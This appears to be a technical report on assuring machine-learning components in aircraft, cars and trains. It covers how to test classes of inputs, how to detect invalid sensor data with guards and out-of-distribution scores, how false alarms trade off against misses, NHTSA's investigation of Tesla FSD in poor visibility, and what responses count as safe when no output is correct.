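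To avoid classes with a single member, Cheng and Yan look for a split that leaves some room around the new test. Ideally, they would find the largest distance ε such that every input within ε of the new test receives the same evaluation. This property is called local robustness, and calculating ε exactly takes too long for large networks. Their faster method finds the new test's nearest neighbours among the earlier tests and moves towards each of them in fixed steps until the evaluation changes. They use the shortest distance at which it changes to decide where to split.

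Suppose the take-off model keeps its output within a safe limit at 16,000, 18,000 and 20,000 feet but exceeds it at 30,000. The tester moves down from 30,000 in steps of 1,000 feet and finds that the output is safe again at 24,000. The tester then splits the class "above range" into two classes near 24,000 feet. This method can miss a narrow band of failures between two steps, and if the model has several inputs, it checks only a few of the directions in which they can vary together.

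Cheng and Yan tried it on a lane-keeping network with three hidden layers of ReLUs and six inputs, such as the car's lateral velocity and its previous steering angle. They sorted the steering command into five groups, from strong left to strong right. Each input began as one interval, and the program split an interval whenever a new test contradicted an earlier one. The last column of the table gives the number of classes, which is the product of the inputs' interval counts.

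| Tests | Intervals for the six inputs | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 |
| 10,000 | 31, 17, 13, 11, 6, 2 | 904,332 |
| 40,000 | 39, 21, 18, 13, 12, 3 | 6,899,256 |
| 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11,689,920 |

The number of intervals grew slowly after 40,000 tests because, according to Cheng and Yan, most new tests agreed with earlier ones. The slow growth is weak evidence that the classes are right. Even if all 80,000 tests fell in different classes, more than 99% of the classes would contain no test, and a new test in an empty class has no earlier result to contradict. The classes also depend on the order in which the program tries to split the inputs. After 1,000 tests, lateral velocity had 28 intervals when it was first in that order and only one when it was last.

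How often a class needs splitting also depends on what the tester checks. The class of altitudes above 15,000 feet may need many splits if the tester checks which setting the model returned, but it may never need one if the tester checks whether the take-off component raised a fault.

### Human categories and numerical arrays

Day, night and snow are categories that people use. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper by Ryan and McDermid for the SAFECOMP 2024 conference, argues that a network's operating domain is fundamentally different because it consists of arrays of numbers. In their example, an image recogniser labelled street art on a building as a bus. They argue that more detailed descriptions of weather and roads may close some gaps but can also create false confidence. They also warn against assuming that fog or rain, which people find difficult, is equally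 difficult for a network.

Random noise lowered the score of Sahu and Carlan's railway network far more than fog did, which supports this warning. A tester who grouped both as "degraded images" and tested only fog would have missed the worse failure.

Ryan and McDermid propose investigating the trained network to find the domain in which it actually works, then designing monitors and other protections for the gaps. They offer no experiment and are unsure whether this is feasible. The result would have to translate into conditions a safety engineer can use, and retraining could change it.

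Two other projects build classes without relying only on human categories. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, proposes calculating the classes from the trained network. *TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) uses only the inputs. It compresses each input into a short list of numbers and groups similar lists into clusters. A second network then checks, in place of a human judge, whether the clusters are distinguishable.

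De Vita and colleagues evaluated the clusters by planting faults in networks. Inputs that revealed a fault were often concentrated in a few clusters, sometimes in just one. When the researchers tested 9% of the inputs, chosen from these clusters, they revealed the faults with a probability of 100%, compared with 65% for a random choice of the same size. This is good evidence that clusters help a tester choose inputs, at least for planted faults. It doesn't support testing only one member of each cluster, since 9% of a large collection is still many tests.

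### Sampling within the class

If members of a class may behave differently, a tester can estimate how often they fail. Suppose a share p of the inputs in the class causes a failure. If the tester draws n inputs independently and at random, all of them pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model fails on a fraction p of a class, it passes n tests drawn independently at random from that class with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that fails on 1% or more of the class would therefore pass 299 such tests less than 5% of the time, so 299 passes without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For small p, the tester needs about 3/p passes without a failure to support a failure rate below p with the same confidence.

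| Passes without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 95% |
| 10 | Below 26% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |
| About 300,000 | Below 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

The single pass that the textbook method requires therefore provides almost no evidence about the rest of the class, unless the tester has another reason to think its members are alike. The largest number in the table is realistic only for fast tests, because 300,000 tests at ten seconds each take about five weeks.

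These are also the smallest numbers of tests that can succeed. A model that fails on 0.5% of the class meets the 1% limit, but it gets through 299 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that allows some failures:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)².

Here p₀ is the permitted failure rate and p is the rate the engineers expect. The risk of rejecting a good model is α, the risk of accepting a bad one is β, and z is the matching value from the normal distribution, which is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With p₀ = 1%, p = 0.5% and both risks at 5%, the tester needs about 3,100 tests.

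All these figures are reliable only if the tests represent the inputs the system will receive. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Wiesbrock therefore assigns a probability to each class in a description of the ODD and draws tests in those proportions.

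There are usually no statistics on invalid inputs comparable to those on pets, weather and railway lines. Sensor failures are rare, and each kind produces its own values. Some invalid inputs come from programming errors that nobody has found. Developers usually fix the errors they do find, so past errors are a poor guide to future ones. A record of rejected inputs helps, but it omits the invalid inputs that the guard failed to detect.

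Suppose a tester draws 299 whole-number altitudes at random between 15,001 and 50,000 feet, each equally likely. In service, a broken sensor nearly always sends 32,767, the largest number in its 16-bit format. The chance that the tests include this value is less than 1%, so all 299 could pass and the system could still fail nearly every time the sensor breaks.

A low average can hide such a problem even if the distribution is right. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It meets this limit on average but misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock proposes checking each group separately. More generally, engineers should divide classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, though Wiesbrock admits that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources.

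For a few classes of invalid input, testers can construct a distribution from valid data. To test frozen cameras, for example, they can take representative recordings of normal operation and freeze each at a random moment. Suh and colleagues' simulated robot never exceeded a joint's speed limit in 150 attempts with a black scene-camera image. If those attempts represent the robot's normal work, they support the conclusion that it would exceed a limit in fewer than 2% of attempts with a black image.

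### Proof over the whole class

A proof covers every input in the class, so it doesn't need a distribution over inputs. Valot and colleagues use interval bound propagation for the helicopter estimator's valid inputs. In this method, the engineer starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates limits for every unit in turn.

Take altitudes from 15,000 to 30,000 feet with any permitted Mach number. After scaling, altitude a lies between 1 and 2, and Mach number m lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one unit computes

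h₁ = max(0, 2a − m − 0.5).

Altitude has a positive weight and Mach number has a negative one, so the unit's value is lowest at the lowest altitude and highest Mach number: 2 × 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It is highest at the highest altitude and lowest Mach number: 2 × 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 3.5. Every input in the class therefore gives this unit a value between 0.5 and 3.5, and these limits are exact for a single unit.

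The limits become loose when the network combines units. Suppose a second unit computes h₂ = max(0, 2a − m − 1), which lies between 0 and 3, and the network returns y = h₁ − h₂. Interval bound propagation combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, so it gives limits of −2.5 and 3.5 for y. But both units depend on the same altitude and Mach number, so these combinations can't occur, and the true output is 0.5 for every input in the class.

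If y must stay between 0 and 1, the network meets the requirement everywhere, but the proof fails because the calculated bounds are too loose. Loose bounds can prevent engineers from proving that a safe network is safe, though they never make an unsafe one look safe. Engineers can tighten the bounds by dividing the class into parts and calculating bounds for each. Dividing altitude into eight slices and Mach number into four gives 32 parts, each with bounds of exactly 0 and 1. With fourteen inputs and only four slices each, there would be 268 million parts.

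An exact method avoids the looseness. Cheng and Yan note that engineers can write a ReLU network with bounded inputs as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit has a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. In the worst case, the number of combinations the solver has to consider doubles with each extra unit, so this works only for small networks.

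Both methods need a bounded class and a requirement for the output. "Above 15,000 feet" has no upper limit, but the sensor's number format sets one. Not-a-number (NaN) lies in no interval, so engineers have to handle it separately. The network must also be able to violate the requirement, so a range limit on an output that has already been clamped, like the helicopter estimator's, doesn't qualify.

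### The guard and the model

The case for letting one test represent its whole class is much stronger for the input guard, because engineers can read its rules. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) proves when a finite set of inputs is enough to test a program with infinitely many possible inputs. The program has a finite number of states, and in each state, conditions on the current input determine the output rule and the next state.

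Even here, a single input may not be enough. If the output should be x² and the programmer wrote 2x, an input of 2 gives 4 in both cases. Huang and Peleska therefore choose inputs that distinguish every pair of output rules wherever their results can differ, and that cover every possible overlap between two conditions. In an example with six conditions and five output rules, four inputs (−11, −2, 7 and 14) are enough for all integers. Tests built from sequences of these inputs can show that a program matches its specification everywhere.

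The proof requires complete lists of the conditions and output rules that the program might contain, and an upper limit on how many states it has. Engineers can often get these from the source code. A range check that raises a fault fits the requirements well. A check for a stuck sensor doesn't fit directly, because it compares the current reading with earlier ones.

Engineers also have to check that the code groups inputs into the same classes as the specification. Suppose the guard converts altitude to a 16-bit number, which returns to 0 after 65,535. It correctly rejects 20,000 feet, but it reads a faulty value of 70,536 as 5,000 and accepts it, even though the specification puts both values in the same class. Tools that infer classes from code can help find such differences, but they may miss the boundaries between classes. In *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded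 Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026), participants gave generally positive ratings to classes that a tool had inferred from conventional programs, but when asked what was missing, they most often named boundary conditions.

A ReLU network also consists of conditions and linear output rules, which anyone with its weights can calculate. However, Huang and Peleska's proof doesn't help with invalid inputs. It compares a program with a specification that gives the correct output for every input, and the take-off model has no such specification above 15,000 feet. A learned detector inside the guard presents the same difficulty, except that its correct response to an invalid input is known.

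For the guard, engineers can show that one test represents a whole class by showing that every value in the class that the number format allows takes the same path and gets the same response. One test from the middle then confirms that the compiled program behaves as expected from the code, and two more check the edge. For the model, they need either a proof that its output meets a stated limit throughout the class or a random sample from a distribution they can justify. Disproving the assumption takes much less work, since two members of the class with different results are enough. A tester can look for such a pair by trying the two ends of the class before running 299 tests.

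## Can invalid inputs be recognised in operation?

Engineers can prove that an input guard follows its rules, but the guard protects the model only if those rules separate invalid inputs from valid ones. A guard can miss an invalid input or raise a false alarm on a valid one. Anyone who relies on the guard instead of testing the model needs both errors to be rare.

The table shows which faults in the take-off component's inputs each kind of guard can catch. It leaves out the model's own confidence, which needs a longer explanation.

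| Fault | Range check | Rate check | Cross-check | ODD region or distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An altitude of 20,000 feet | Yes | If the reading jumps | If the reading is wrong | Yes |
| Altitude stuck at 2,000 feet during a climb | No | If it also requires some movement | Yes, after a delay | Rarely |
| Metres read as feet since power-on | No | No | If the sensors don't share the conversion | Sometimes |
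| Mach 0.1 at 200 knots and 15 degrees Celsius | No | No | If it computes Mach number from the other two | If all three are parameters |
| 20,000 feet scaled to 2,000, starting in mid-flight | No | Yes, at the jump | If only one sensor has the fault | No |
| Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air | No | No | No | If temperature is a parameter |

### Range and rate checks

A range check with correct limits catches every value outside them and almost never raises a false alarm. A unit error, such as reading feet as metres, can leave values within the limits, so the check catches only some of these errors. Hodge and colleagues mention software that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a component accepts −40 to 55 degrees Celsius and the sensor sends Fahrenheit, the check rejects the readings only on days warmer than about 13 degrees Celsius, so a test in winter could miss the error.

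A rate check compares each reading with the one before. If an altitude sensor sends twenty readings a second, an aircraft climbing at 6,000 feet per minute gains only 5 feet between readings. A fall from 20,000 to 2,000 feet in that time is impossible, so the check catches a scaling error that begins in flight. It misses a scaling error that has been there since power-on, because that error causes no jump between readings.

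Sensor noise makes the limit hard to choose. A working altimeter whose readings fluctuate by 10 feet would constantly break a 5-foot limit, so engineers widen the limit or average several readings, which makes the check miss slower faults. Even without these changes, the check misses drift. A sensor whose error grows by one foot a second never breaks the limit, but after ten minutes its reading is off by 600 feet.

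A rate check can also reject good readings after a dropout. If the sensor drops out for two seconds, the aircraft may have climbed 200 feet by the next reading. A check that still allows a change of only 5 feet rejects that reading, keeps the old value for comparison, and goes on rejecting good readings for the rest of the climb. The limit therefore has to grow with the time since the last accepted reading, and testers should include a dropout followed by good data.

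### Cross-checks between sensors

If two altimeters disagree, the component can detect a fault but cannot tell which altimeter is wrong. With three, it can use the middle value and ignore one bad sensor. Because the readings are noisy, the component must allow some disagreement. If each altimeter's random error has a standard deviation of 50 feet, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 71 feet. A limit of 150 feet on the difference rejects 3.4% of good pairs. A limit of 300 feet rejects about one in 45,000, but misses most faults smaller than 300 feet.

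The larger weakness of the cross-check is that one cause can make both sensors fail. Suppose each altimeter fails in one flight out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one flight out of 100 million. If 5% of failures have a cause that affects both, such as ice or a common piece of conversion code, both fail in about one flight out of 200,000, which is 500 times as often. When the shared cause gives both sensors the same wrong value, the cross-check raises no alarm.

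Sensors of different kinds share fewer causes of failure. Fog can blind two identical cameras at once, while radar usually works through it. Engineers can also use a physical law to compare different quantities, for example by computing Mach number from airspeed and temperature. Cross-checks cannot detect that an aircraft is flying too high, for example at 20,000 feet, because the sensors agree and are correct, so the system must also check altitude against a limit.

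### An ODD region computed from data

Limits on single parameters describe a box, and real operating conditions rarely fill a box. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, from the German Aerospace Center, computes the region from recorded operation instead. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point, and the affinity of a new input x to anchor i falls with distance. In one dimension,

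αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2wᵢ²),

where wᵢ is the width of that anchor's influence. The method combines the affinities of all N anchors into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

An input one width away from a single anchor scores 0.61. If two anchors are at that distance, it scores 0.85, because each anchor adds support. The input counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold.

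The data also determine the widths and the threshold. Anchors with close neighbours get large widths, up to √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbours, and isolated anchors get much smaller ones. Repeated records of the same condition count once, so an aircraft that spends hours at one altitude doesn't enlarge the region around that altitude. Engineers choose what share of valid inputs they are willing to exclude, say 10%, and set the threshold using valid records they held back. If they have examples of conditions that must stay outside the region, the program shrinks the most influential anchors until each example scores below a chosen maximum.

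The researchers tested the method on data for two parts of a future collision-avoidance system for aircraft, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. In one experiment, they removed a region from the vertical data and counted how many held-out points from that region a guard wrongly accepted.

| How engineers draw the region | Excluded points wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains the data | 54.7% |
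| Computed region, without examples from the excluded part | 4.2% |
| Computed region, with such examples | 0.55% |

The last figure is the least useful for unforeseen inputs, because the program had examples of exactly what it had to exclude. The 4.2% figure is a better guide, though it too comes from a single excluded region.

The region also leaves out valid conditions. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid inputs, it contained 59% of the test points inside the ODD for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal system. These shares are far below 90% because half of the test points came from anywhere in slightly enlarged parameter ranges, including large areas that the recorded flights never visited. In service, the rejection rate should stay near 10% as long as operation resembles the recorded flights. The paper didn't test what happens when operation drifts away from them.

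More parameters make the region harder to compute. In an artificial five-parameter example with sparse data, the default widths and a fixed threshold gave a region whose overlap with the true one was at most 3% of their combined volume. Narrower widths raised this to as much as 59%. An engineer without a known ODD to compare against might not notice the difference, but setting the threshold from held-back data keeps the rate of wrongly excluded inputs near its target. The computation also grows with the data, because a simple implementation compares every new input with every anchor, and the vertical data set has 622,110 anchors.

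The region shows where the data are dense, which the paper distinguishes from safety. If the recorded flights include a dangerous condition that nobody labelled, the region includes it and the guard will accept it, while a harmless condition that nobody recorded falls outside the region. Unlike a yes-or-no limit, the score falls gradually as the aircraft leaves familiar conditions, so the system can warn the crew before the score reaches the threshold.

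### Distance and density scores

Other guards score how far an input lies from the training data without drawing an ODD. One common score, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how features vary together. Take two features scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The squared distance of a point (a, b) from the centre is

D² = (a² − 2 × 0.9ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²).

For (2, 2) this gives a distance of about 2.1, and for (2, −2) about 8.9. Range checks on the two features treat these points alike, because every value is two standard deviations from its mean. The distance score flags (2, −2) as a combination that hardly ever occurs, so it can catch some swapped features, wrong units and impossible combinations for which nobody wrote a rule.

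A density score estimates how common similar inputs are, but it can mislead when inputs have many features. Suppose the helicopter weight estimator's 350 input features were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly all real inputs would then lie between 16 and 22 units from the centre, because the small deviations of 350 features add up. The density is nevertheless highest at the centre, where every feature has its average value. If all the readings are missing and pre-processing replaces each with its average, the result is that point, and a guard that rejects only low densities accepts it. Engineers can also set an upper limit on the density, so that the guard rejects inputs too close to the average.

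Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are, so for images these guards usually measure distance in the network's internal activity. If training never taught the network to separate two kinds of image, both may produce almost identical activity, and the guard may fail to separate them too. Sahu and Carlan's monitor worked this way, and it accepted some snowy images that the stop-sign network got wrong.

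A learned detector is also a model that must be assured. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* left neural detectors out of its comparisons because each would need its own training, safety argument and operational design domain (ODD).

### Why confidence fails far from the data

The cheapest guard of all is the model's own confidence. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and a guard can reject any input whose highest probability is too low. With two classes, the stated probability of the leading class is

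p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the gap between the two scores. Suppose the gap is 2 at the edge of the training data and grows in proportion to distance.

| Distance, with the edge of the data at 1 | Score gap | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 |

A guard that requires 95% confidence would reject the input at the edge of the data and accept the one ten times as far out. This is because the probability only compares the two classes with each other and doesn't measure how well either one fits the input.

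Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU networks generally behave this way. Their paper is *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*. An input that moves straight out from the origin eventually stays in one of the network's linear pieces for good. In that piece the score of class k for the input tx is

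f_k(tx) = t(v_k · x) + a_k,

where t is the distance factor and v_k and a_k are constants of the piece. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the rest by a gap that grows in proportion to t, so its stated probability approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have identical slopes v_k in any piece.

Some remedies only move the problem further from the data. If engineers divide all the scores by 10, the gap of 20 appears at distance 100 instead of 10. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise, which helps with inputs near the noise they used, but the theorem still applies because the result is still a ReLU network. Adding an "invalid" class doesn't solve the problem either, because the network will still be nearly certain of one class far from the data, and that class may not be "invalid".

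The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, such as an altitude with a scaling error. Pixel values can't, so it doesn't apply to a photograph of an unfamiliar object. Kang and colleagues found that outputs drift towards a constant for strange images, which would tend to lower confidence and so help a guard. Confidence may therefore be worth using for some images, once engineers have measured it on the kinds they expect. It is a poor guard for numerical features, and the take-off model has no class probability to check because it returns a control setting.

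Several networks trained separately on the same data can do better, because their outputs may differ where there are no data. The two networks that approximated x² give different outputs at x = −3, so a guard that compares them rejects that input. To the right of the data, however, their outputs are identical, so the guard accepts x = 10 even though both outputs are far too low there.

### What the false alarms cost

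Whether a given error rate is good enough depends on how often invalid inputs occur. Suppose one input in 10,000 is invalid, and a detector catches 95% of invalid inputs with false alarms on 5% of valid ones. In a million inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 invalid ones but also raises 49,995 false alarms among the 999,900 valid ones, so only about one alarm in 530 is real.

| False alarms on valid inputs | Invalid inputs caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
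|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At twenty inputs a second, a million inputs take about 14 hours, and the first detector raises a false alarm every second on average, which no crew would tolerate. A region that excludes 10% of valid inputs, as in the collision-avoidance experiment, would raise about twice as many. Detectors are often published with figures of 95% detection and a few per cent of false alarms, and readers who don't convert these into alarms per second may think such a detector is nearly ready for use.

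Combining guards raises the false-alarm rate if any one of them can reject an input. Fourteen independent guards, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, together reject about 1.4% of valid inputs.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every input separately. A sensor that fails for five seconds sends 100 invalid readings in a row, so the 100 invalid inputs in 14 hours may all come from one failure. Engineers can therefore require three consecutive alarms before the system reacts. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen about 125 times per million inputs instead of 49,995, and a five-second failure would almost certainly still trigger the guard. But the shadow of a bridge or an unusual cloud can cause false alarms on dozens of successive images, and then waiting for three alarms only adds delay. It therefore makes more sense to measure false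 alarms per hour of real operation than per image in a test set.

The low base rate of invalid inputs matters little for a range check, because its false-alarm rate can be practically zero. It is a serious problem for statistical scores, which engineers need for faults that no written rule covers. The system's response to an alarm also matters, since some fallbacks cause little disruption and others end the journey.

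### Inputs that pass every guard

A guard that receives only the current altitude and Mach number must give the same answer whenever those two numbers are the same. An aircraft at 2,000 feet and one at 20,000 feet with a scaling error both produce a reading of 2,000. A better statistical test can't distinguish them, because the guard receives the same input for both. The guard therefore misses inliers, and it similarly misses novelties because the attribute that makes them dangerous isn't among its inputs.

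Theory supports this. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that, in general, no method of training a detector only on valid examples is guaranteed to approach the lowest possible error on whatever invalid inputs turn up later. Overlap between valid and invalid inputs is one obstacle, though they also identified narrower conditions under which the guarantee is possible. For example, the scaling error could be absent from one fleet but make most readings of 2,000 feet wrong in another. If the valid training flights are the same for both fleets, training produces the same detector, which can't both accept a reading of 2,000 feet in the first fleet and reject it in the second, as it should.

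Recognising these inputs takes more information, such as the second altimeter and the extra ODD parameter that Kaakai and colleagues call for. Once temperature has its own limits, a simple range check catches the take-off in unusually warm air. Earlier readings can also expose an inlier if they include the jump.

Each extra parameter needs a sensor, with its own invalid classes, and spreads the training data more thinly. If engineers divide every parameter into ten intervals, two parameters give 100 combinations and three give 1,000. Ten thousand recorded take-offs provide an average of 100 examples per combination with two parameters, but only ten with three. Adding every attribute that might matter would leave most combinations empty, and a guard that required training data for an input's combination would reject most take-offs.

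Engineers can also look for problems across many inputs at once. Hodge and colleagues describe a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, an average temperature of 50 degrees over a month of winter flights is suspicious, even though a single reading of 50 is not. A novelty may instead change the right answers without changing the averages. To find it, engineers have to compare outputs with the truth afterwards, for example by weighing some helicopters on the ground and checking the estimates. Both methods improve the guard for later flights but do not protect the flight on which the problem first appears.

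### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Millions of cars already use a guard for degraded camera images. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-only driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and developed a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

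The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes of the same kind in Tesla's answers, and in each the car either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

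Tesla began work on an updated detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA has concerns about both the original detector and the update. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA is also examining six more incidents that may be related.

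These findings are preliminary and don't include an error rate. The investigators started from crashes, so nobody outside Tesla can tell from these cases how often the detector worked. The count may also be too low, because Tesla said that gaps in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The cases do show that a guard can fail in ordinary glare and dust. The base-rate problem is milder here than in the take-off example, since such conditions are fairly common on the road.

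They also show that a correct alarm can come too late. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 31 metres a second, so an alert one second before impact leaves the driver almost no time to look up and brake. A test that checks only whether the detector eventually raised an alarm would count this alert as a success.

The regulator, NHTSA, has asked for the missing numbers in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July. NHTSA requests counts of true and false alarms for two versions of the detector, and counts of the times each version was right or wrong not to raise an alarm. It also requests the number of training examples that contain fog, glare or dust. It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how much longer it takes to issue an alert, and which conditions it can't recognise at all.

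Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, whether those changes led to more misses, and why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Other questions concern public statements, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A post isn't a specification, but if fog and glare count as normal operation, engineers have no limit for the guard to enforce.

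Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. A crash occurred on 13 October, but investigators haven't linked it to visibility. Later that month, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis.

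## What counts as a pass when no output is correct?

After a system detects fog or an impossible altitude, it still has to respond, and a tester has to judge the response. When the take-off model is given an altitude of 20,000 feet, the tester has no correct setting to compare with the output.

### When a requirement doesn't apply

A requirement for a model usually has the form "if conditions C hold, the output must satisfy R". For the "no entry" sign detector on a taxiing aircraft, R is that the network misses the sign in at most one image in ten, and C includes a working, calibrated and firmly mounted camera. If a tester covers the lens, C is false, so no output can violate the requirement, whether the network misses the sign or reports it by luck. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the network meets the requirement.

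*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* builds this restriction into its definition of failure. It calls a response correct if it is the required response, and gives the model's probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) × Pr(x), summed over all x in X.

Here X is the set of inputs the ODD describes, Pr(x) is the probability of x, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the response to x is incorrect and 0 otherwise. A black image from a covered lens is outside X, so the sum has no term for it.

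Mixing invalid images into an ordinary test set therefore distorts the result, and it can do so in either direction. A network that misses the sign in 80 of 1,000 valid images meets the limit of one in ten. If the tester adds 50 black images, the network misses those too, and its miss rate rises to 12.4%. Another network misses 120 of 1,000 valid images, which is too many. With 300 images from outside the ODD that it happens to get right, its rate falls to 9.2%, and it appears to pass. (A novelty is different: it satisfies every written condition, so the requirement applies and a wrong output is a real failure.)

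Hodge and colleagues warn that engineers can't assume a system's safety guarantees hold outside its ODD. A test outside the ODD is meaningful when some layer has a requirement for that case. For example, if the ML constituent must raise a fault within a tenth of a second of receiving a black image, the run with the covered lens can fail. That run tests the constituent but provides no evidence about the network's accuracy. If no layer has a requirement for the case, the tester should report a gap in the specification instead of recording a pass.

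### Possible responses

The table lists eight responses that engineers can require. The last column describes how a system could pass each check and still be dangerous.

| Required response | What the tester checks | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | The program keeps running and answers on time | It sends a normal-looking setting computed from a bad altitude |
| Bounded output | Every output stays within fixed limits | A steering angle of 3 degrees is within the limits but takes the car off a straight road |
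| Invalidity flag | The flag appears with the first affected output and stays on until good data return | The program that uses the output ignores the flag |
| Rejection | Nothing acts on the model's output | A car loses its steering command halfway through a lane change |
| Safe default | The system switches to the specified value | The default is "steer straight ahead" and the car is in a bend |
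| Last good value for a limited time | The system uses the last valid value and drops it at the time limit | A robot arm keeps its last speed while a person steps in front of it |
| Handover to a person | The person receives a warning and has control before the system lets go | The driver is asleep |
| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | The vehicle reaches a specified state, such as a standstill, without a collision | The car stops on a level crossing |

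Rejecting a bad reading is a good response before a manoeuvre starts, but it can be the wrong one once the manoeuvre is under way. A car that moves sideways at 1 metre per second crosses a lane 3.5 metres wide in 3.5 seconds. If its steering command disappears, it may continue into the lane beyond. The requirement therefore has to specify whether, in each phase, the car should refuse to start the lane change, finish it or return to the original lane. Testers then have to inject the same fault at several moments, as Suh and colleagues did with their robots' cameras.

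Engineers can calculate the time limit for a last good value. If the rest of the system tolerates an error of E and the true value changes by at most r per second, the limit is

T = E / r.

If the tolerance is 100 feet of altitude error and the climb rate is 2,000 feet per minute, or 33 feet per second, the limit T is 3 seconds. If the last reading before the fault was 40 feet off, only 60 feet of the tolerance remain and the limit falls to 1.8 seconds. A tester should check the system just before and just after the limit.

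Many systems need several of these responses in sequence. The take-off component might use the last altitude for 3 seconds, then set the flag, then switch to a conventional program. The test passes only if all three happen in the right order and on time.

### Five kinds of unsafe output

Hodge and colleagues list invalid inputs and unsafe outputs as separate things for a system to detect. Unsafe outputs on invalid inputs fall into five classes, and each needs a different check.

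- *Plausible but wrong.* The output is in the normal range and changes at a normal rate, such as an estimate of 3,200 kilograms for a helicopter that weighs 3,800. The tester can find the error only by comparing the output with the truth.
- *Extreme.* The output is far outside the normal range, as when a network that expects altitudes between 0 and 1 receives 5,000. A simple limit catches it.
- *Frozen.* The output stays the same while the situation changes, such as a constant steering angle on a winding road. To see this, the tester needs a sequence in which a working system would change its output.
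- *Oscillating.* The output jumps back and forth, for instance because an altitude close to a limit makes the component alternate between the model and the fallback. Each value may be acceptable by itself, so the tester has to count the reversals.
- *Confidently misclassified.* A classifier gives a wrong label with a high probability, such as 99% for "speed limit 80" when the image shows a cow. The tester checks the probability as well as the label, because other parts of the system may use it to decide whether to act.

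A confident misclassification is also plausible but wrong. It should be a separate category because a system that ignores uncertain labels would have been safe if the model had given the same label with 40% confidence.

### From a frozen camera to a missed warning

The sign detector shows how a plausible output can become a hazard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* assumes a working camera, so the following trace extends its example to a camera that freezes just before a "no entry" sign comes into view.

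1. The camera keeps sending the same picture of an empty taxiway, with fresh time stamps.
2. Pre-processing prepares each copy as usual.
3. The network finds no sign, which is correct for the picture it received.
4. Post-processing counts no detections in twelve images, so it doesn't confirm a sign.
5. The braking controller sends no alert.
6. A distracted crew taxis past the sign into a prohibited area.

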